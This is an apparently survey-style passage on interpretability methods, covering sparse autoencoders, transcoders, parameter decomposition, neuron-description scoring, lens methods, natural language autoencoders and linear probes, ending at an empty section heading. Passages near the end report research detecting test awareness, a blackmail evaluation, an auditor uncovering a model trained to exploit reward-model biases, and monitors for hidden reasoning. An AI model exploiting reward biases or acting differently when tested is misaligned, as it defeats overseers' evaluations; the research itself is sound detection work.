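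Top-k SAEs avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input. This also lets researchers set the number of active features directly, but a simple input then gets as many as a complicated one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so the number can vary from one input to another. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

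Researchers at Anthropic published the first large demonstration in 2023. They decomposed the activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and the resulting features more often represented a single concept than the neurons did. By 2024 researchers had scaled the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In the Claude experiments, a larger SAE had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. These results raised hopes that a large enough dictionary would contain all of a model's true features.

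### Reconstruction error and dead features

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and the usual test of how much the error matters is to put x̂ in place of x while the model runs. Researchers often express the result as the loss recovered:

(L_mean − L_SAE) / (L_mean − L_original).

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L_mean its loss when an average replaces the representation. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which is 768 numbers wide. Four of them gave these results:

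| SAE features | Active at a time | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger cut the error by a little over half. The percentages also make the SAEs look better than they are, because replacing the whole residual stream with an average does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. A harsher measure compares the model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction with its loss earlier in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a 16-million-feature SAE on one layer, GPT-4's loss matched its loss 10 per cent of the way through training.

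Many experiments add the reconstruction error back so that the model behaves normally. This is reasonable for testing the effect of one feature, but it doesn't explain what the model computes with that error.

Some SAE features stop activating during training. A common remedy for these dead features is an extra loss term that trains them to reconstruct whatever the live features missed. This doesn't always work, so an SAE can have far fewer active features than its nominal size suggests. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used this remedy in top-k SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-70m. They then counted the features that activated at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. The share was 97.3 per cent at k = 64 and 89.4 per cent at k = 128, but only 21.4 per cent at k = 256.

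### Splitting, and why size changes the answer

When researchers train a larger SAE, a broad feature may split into several narrower ones. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, a feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, became three features in a larger SAE, one of which responded to digits. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for tokens starting with a capital L and a small l in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They detect such splits by training a probe for a property on the best single feature, then on the best two. A clear rise in the F1 score, which both false alarms and misses lower, suggests that the property is split between features. Such a split does little harm, since both parts are easy to recognise.

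A larger dictionary can also contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one could learn nine features, one for each combination, and activate only the "blue square" feature. Sparsity favours the larger dictionary, although "blue square" is less basic than "blue" or "square".

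To look for compound features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

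Small dictionaries have the opposite fault of missing features. Leask and colleagues compared feature directions in SAEs of different sizes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, whereas adding features with a close counterpart generally made them worse because the same information then counted twice. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

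### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the affected feature seems to have a clear meaning. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe on the same representation detects the initial S. A feature for the word "short" activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of first letter. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

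The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and that both are present at strength 1. Separate features need activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them produces the same sum with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as accurate, provided that the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another.

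They define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of cases that the probe classifies correctly. If a probe correctly identified 1,000 words starting with S and 50 of them showed absorption, the rate would be 5 per cent. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

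Looking at the inputs that most activate a feature will not reveal absorption. Detecting it requires a set of labelled inputs on which the feature should be active. This matters a great deal if someone wants to use an SAE feature to detect bias or deception, because the feature could look right on all the inputs that most activate it and still miss some cases.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are one attempted repair. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, training covers several dictionary sizes at once, and each size m must rebuild the representation from the first m features alone:

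x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = Σ_{i≤m} f_i d_i + b,

where d_i is the direction of feature i. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 features and "short" comes later. The 1,000-feature dictionary has to rebuild the representation of "short" without a feature for the word, so switching off "starts with S" would now increase the error. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these SAEs are among the best at removing a chosen concept, but nothing guarantees that the same useful features will recur in another training run. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy in more directly. Earlier methods paired a general feature with a specific one if the specific one activated only when the general one did, and *Tree SAE* adds a condition on how the two reconstruct the representation.

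### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Two SAEs can also learn different features when their size, data and settings are the same. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights, then matched each feature in one with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared portion was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

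Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a basic part of the model, especially since SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also produce features with plausible descriptions. Overlap fell as dictionary size and k increased, and rose with longer training.

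The instability may matter less for performance than it appears from these numbers. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75 per cent of the others. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones activated less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and were more likely to respond to fragments of words. Removing unstable features raised the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their less frequent activation.

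Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the representation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. That region had fewer dimensions than the one covered by the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that each run learns a different set of axes within the same region. This is a local version of the rotation problem that affects disentangled representations.

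The number of active features, k, greatly affects how many features recur across training runs. Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. After a billion tokens of training, 64 per cent of features were stable at k = 64 and 56 per cent at k = 128, but only 3 per cent at k = 256. Dead features explain part of that drop, but even among live features only about 16 per cent were stable. Using six statistics from a single run, Lim and colleagues could rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. All their runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match.

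To make features more stable across runs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed representations almost as well as an ordinary one and had more stable features. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes the training method and reports better agreement between seeds. It also shows that the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy, came from giving every run the same initial weights.

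### Transcoders

One response to all these faults is to go back to neurons, which Arora and colleagues found to be as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's behaviour. Another is to keep learned features but change what they have to reproduce. An SAE takes in and rebuilds the same representation, so it describes what is present at one point in the model and leaves out how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

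f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec,

with a loss of ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty or a limit on active features. It replaces the block's computation with a wider and sparser one, in which each feature has weights for what it detects and a direction that it adds to the output. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature add to the outputs of several layers.

Transcoders can show how features in one layer feed those in the next, but they share some of the faults of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the dictionary size of two kinds of transcoder from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, and the geometry of the new features indicated that features were splitting into narrower ones. Superposition also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and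 Conerly describe the resulting interference as a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed it further. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first that its developers applied to a full language model. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

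W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the input with V_c and outputs U_c multiplied by the result. For example, a matrix that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2 can be split into one subcomponent for each multiplication. On the input (1, 0), the second subcomponent outputs zero, so removing it would not change the matrix's output.

In a real model, a small auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g for every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and checks that the model's output stays nearly the same. Some of these multipliers are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Training also keeps the importance values low, so that few subcomponents count as necessary for any one token.

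This check discourages splitting. If VPD replaced one subcomponent with ten narrow near-copies and marked only one as necessary for each input, the other nine would have an importance of 0. The check could then switch them on in any combination, and the output would become far too large. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main run, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

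In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD found 9,972 live subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were active at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place, 2.84 with random multipliers, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to 11.8 per cent of the model's training compute. The figure for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced just one layer, was similar at 10 per cent, but the comparison is only rough because the models differ so much in size.

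VPD had a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the standard way. The advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the same objectives, although VPD performed better when the test differed from the training objective. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder features. VPD also works on attention blocks, where it found a pair of subcomponents, spread over several heads, that direct attention to recent tokens.

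The decomposition is only moderately robust. Its outputs had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 25 after 160 steps. Some subcomponents also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along V_c or against it, so VPD has not removed polysemanticity completely.

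## Describing what a node encodes and testing the description

Researchers usually follow four steps to work out what a node encodes, whether it is a neuron or an SAE feature. They collect the inputs that activate the node most strongly and propose a description that fits them. They then use the description to predict the node's activations on new inputs. Finally, they change the activation and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the description implies.

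Suppose a neuron in a language model activates most strongly on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille". The descriptions "French cities" and "place names" both fit these examples. If the neuron also activates on "Toulouse" but not on "Madrid", the first description is better. These activations don't show how the neuron affects the model's output. To test that, researchers could raise the neuron's activation while the model continues a story set in Spain, and see whether the story starts to mention France.

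### Matching filters to labelled images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the first three steps for networks that classify images. The nodes in these networks are convolutional filters, each of which applies the same weights at every position in an image. A filter therefore produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the image it responded. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel.

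For each filter k, they first find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole dataset. They enlarge the activation map of each image x to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k(x). They then compare the mask with the region L_c(x) that carries the label for concept c:

IoU_k,c = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

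This score, the intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with each count summed over the images. If a filter's masks cover 200 pixels, lamps cover 300 and the two share 100, the union is 400 pixels and the score is 0.25.

Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, so this filter would pass easily. It would still pass if the two regions kept the same areas but shared only 20 pixels. A detector may therefore outline its concept very poorly. When a filter passes for several concepts, the method keeps only the highest-scoring one, which can make a polysemantic filter appear to have a single meaning. Changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

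To check the labels, the researchers showed raters the 15 images that most activated each filter in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, with the active patches highlighted. The raters decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. The percentages below cover only interpretable filters, meaning those for which raters had accepted an earlier description written by a person.

| Layer | Filters people could interpret | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
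|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where the dataset's colours and textures matched only a minority of the filters well. The method can only assign concepts from its dataset, so a filter that responds to something else gets a low score or the wrong name, even if a person can easily tell what it responds to.

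Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual filters match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They replaced the 256 filters of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo without changing any classification. The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with single filters. This fits the argument that a nonlinearity makes individual nodes natural axes, though the experiment covered only labelled concepts.

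### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Text datasets rarely label every concept in every word. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 supply the concepts for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Out of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

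A correlation can be high even when the explanation misses part of what a neuron does. Here is an invented case in which the explanation is "French cities":

| | The | museum | in | Paris | opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.975 because one large activation outweighs all the others. The neuron's weaker response to "museum" hardly affects the score, although it might be the first sign that the neuron encodes a second meaning.

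Lists of top-activating examples hide weak activations even more. Suppose a node activates on 10,000 tokens, and the strongest 100 come from recipes while the other 9,900 come from chemistry papers. The top 20 examples, which are 0.2 per cent of the tokens that activate the node, will all come from recipes, and anyone who reads only those will describe it as a cookery node.

A neuron's description can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the language model BERT whose top sentences had an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt the description. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the illusion arises partly because each common dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

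Sampling from the whole range of activations, and from more than one dataset, makes both mistakes less likely. Testing a description in several ways also helps. Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions with simulation, detection (picking out the texts on which a neuron activates) and input synthesis (writing new texts to activate it).

### Scores that reward the wrong description

Some scores favour descriptions that are plainly too broad or too narrow. Suppose a node activates on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and all 100 are names of French cities. Four descriptions would score as follows:

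| Description | Tokens it picks out | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cities | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Place names | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.1 |
| Paris | 50 | 50% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| Never active | 0 | 0% | undefined | 99% | 0 |

Recall is the share of the node's active tokens that the description picks out. Precision is the share of the picked-out tokens that activate the node. A test that uses only top-activating examples measures recall, so "place names" would score as well as "French cities" for a node that activates only on French cities. If a node is off for 99 per cent of tokens, the claim that it never activates is 99 per cent accurate. Intersection over union falls when a description is too broad or too narrow.

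Using equal numbers of active and inactive tokens doesn't solve the problem. In a test with 100 active tokens and 100 inactive ones chosen at random, only about nine of the inactive ones would be place names, so the description "place names" would still be about 95 per cent accurate. The test needs inactive tokens that are near misses, such as "Madrid". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves by drastically changing the concept labels, and found that many commonly used scores hardly moved. A score that stays the same after such changes can't be evidence that a description is right.

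### Reading a representation through the output vocabulary

A node's inputs may have little to do with what it makes the model write, as with the neuron that adds "John" to text about a password-cracking program. Descriptions from the output side start with the tokens that a node or representation makes more likely. The simplest method is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer ends by normalising its final residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to the residual stream h_ℓ of an earlier layer ℓ:

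softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Researchers can multiply W_U by a single neuron's output vector to list the tokens that the neuron directly promotes or suppresses.

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. For example, a residual stream might hold only two numbers, with the final layer reading the first as support for "cat" and the second as support for "dog". If the later layers swap the two numbers, an early representation of (2, 1) looks like "cat" through the logit lens but reaches the output as (1, 2), which favours "dog".

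Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens often brittle and propose the tuned lens instead. For each block of the model, they train a small translator, consisting of a weighted sum and a constant, to turn the block's representation into a prediction over the vocabulary that matches the model's eventual output. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), this training target means that when a model works out an answer in several internal steps, the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer and miss the steps.

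Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream when one number of an earlier residual stream changes slightly. The lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where t is the token position of the earlier representation and t′ is the same or any later position. The average covers positions in 1,000 texts. The readout is then

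softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

In the two-number example, the Jacobian is the matrix that swaps the numbers. Multiplying (2, 1) by it gives (1, 2), so the readout correctly favours "dog". Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens. In a real model, the later layers act differently in every context, and averaging the Jacobian over contexts keeps what their effects have in common. The result is a ranked list of words that the representation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

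Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, although it appeared in neither the instruction nor the copied sentence. When they told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" in early layers to "nine" and then to "seven". In the last few layers, it switched to the next piece of the sentence.

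Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. The researchers also tested whether these directions causally affect the model's answers. After the model had chosen soccer when asked to think of a sport, they exchanged the "soccer" and "rugby" components of its representation, and the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

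Some effect on the answer is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions by how they affect output. In a more demanding test, the researchers recorded the model's representations while asking it about each concept. They split each representation into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder, then used the two parts for swaps of equal size. Swaps using the lens part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder, even though the remainder held about 93 per cent of the variance. The lens seems to find the part of a representation that the model can put into words. That part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer, so a list of lens words is far from a complete description.

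A word can also be missing from the readout while the model is using the factor it names, so its absence is weak evidence that a layer lacks that factor. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When its task was to continue the passage, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the top lens words. When it was asked about the time of the events instead, "past" did appear while it was reading the same passage.

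In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes computing the sensitivities in a way that passes on fewer errors and gives clearer readouts in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built this change into the J++ lens. It groups similar representations within a layer, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians into what is still one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly serve to discard groups with poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, though they present the work as preliminary.

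An attempt to reproduce the advantage on small models failed. *J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2 by measuring how highly each lens ranks the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. It also did better at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. However, the post averaged the Jacobian lens over only 30 texts, or 150 in a repeat, instead of 1,000, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The main tests also concerned upcoming tokens, not the unspoken intermediate steps for which Gurnee and colleagues recommend their lens. The result is a reason to check the method on each new model, but it doesn't contradict the findings on Claude.

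One of the post's side experiments shows that a high score can be misleading. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the Jacobian's entries made the lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can rank them highly and score well without extracting anything from the representation.

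Gurnee and colleagues also compare the lens directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in the brain. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant whether or not the analogy holds, but warns that analysis done after the fact is easy to overinterpret.

### Translating representations into prose

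*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a representation in ordinary prose. Prose can express a relationship such as "the user is probably not a native speaker", which a list of words can't. NLAs work like SAEs, except that the code is a passage of text.

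An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert a representation h into its prompt in place of a token, and it writes a description z. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads z and produces a new representation, AR(z). Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the NLA's error divided by the error from always guessing the average representation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

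The two models learn together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with the descriptions as inputs and the original representations as targets. Gradients cannot pass back through the verbaliser's output, which is a sequence of separate words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each representation, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely.

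This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that the representations came from, and added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. After training on the summaries alone, the fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

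The researchers checked the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of the information a representation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. If the verbaliser had been passing information through odd word choices, the reconstructions should have become much worse, but they became only slightly worse.

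The causal evidence is mixed. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and also replaced related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's representation. The intervention worked about half the time, producing couplets that ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other couplets were incoherent.

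In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steering the model in the same way produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't simply add the word the model then wrote. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

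### Plausible but false descriptions

NLA descriptions contain false statements about the text at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors are hard to notice because they fit the subject. Broad statements about a passage's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

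The researchers can make these checks because they have the original text, but they have no comparable record for checking statements about what the model has inferred or intends. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may add conclusions that the representation doesn't contain. An NLA doesn't show which part of the representation led to which statement, so it can't establish what any single node encodes.

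An NLA description is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test with another method. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, its NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the prompt had given any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in their original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

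Tests of whether a model represents that it is being evaluated have no such direct confirmation. The researchers flagged a transcript if the description at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated awareness of a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this share as a way to compare evaluations, not as an estimate of how strongly the model suspects a test. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they flagged fewer transcripts using the NLA's descriptions than using the model's own written statements.

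In another experiment, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Auditors with an NLA could identify the root cause without the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. The verbaliser started as a copy of the investigated model, so it had also learned from the training documents about these biases. That makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the representation and how much from the verbaliser's own weights. The results also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

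Other researchers have trained language models to answer specific questions about a representation, such as which language a text is in. These "activation oracles" let researchers ask more targeted questions, but a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question changed their oracles' scores by as much as 10 per cent, and that the oracles gave confident false answers.

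The computation NLAs require limits how widely they can be used. The reinforcement learning for one open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Describing each representation then takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A change of priorities

Two of the research groups best known for trying to reverse-engineer whole networks have since shifted towards methods with more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar one at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these interact. Lindsey judges that such a complete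 account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

Researchers want to describe what nodes encode partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating representations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

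## Testing whether a layer holds a given factor

Researchers probe a layer by choosing a factor, such as the sentiment of a review, and testing whether a small classifier can predict it from the layer's activations. They don't need to know which nodes encode the factor, or whether any single node does. When they describe a node or a representation, by contrast, they start from it and look for a concept that fits.

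### How a linear probe works

Researchers freeze the network, run it on labelled inputs and record one layer's activations. They then train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations and measure its accuracy on inputs that it did not see in training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used

softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the layer's representation and W and b are the probe's own weights and biases. Training changes only W and b, so the probe can't affect the network.

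With two labels, a linear probe works like a single extra node. It takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations, turns the sum into a probability and applies a threshold.

Alain and Bengio attached probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 51 per cent after 13 of the network's 16 blocks and 31 per cent after the last. Deeper layers make the class easier for a linear classifier to extract. They don't add information about the class, because each layer computes its values from earlier ones and can only keep or lose information about the photograph.

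### What the choice of probe assumes

A linear probe can detect a factor only if a weighted sum of activations separates the factor's values. Suppose a factor is present when two nodes have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A weighted sum with a threshold can classify at most three of these four cases correctly, but a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a factor is absent. When a nonlinear probe succeeds, however, the probe itself may have done much of the computation needed to obtain the factor.

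Researchers can also choose among several linear probes. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to read language learners' proficiency from models' representations of their essays. Their linear regression probe assumed that the proficiency levels lie at equal intervals along one direction. Ordinal regression kept the single direction but let the intervals vary, and logistic regression gave each level its own direction. They also used two small neural networks, which allowed for curved arrangements.

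### When the probe does the learning

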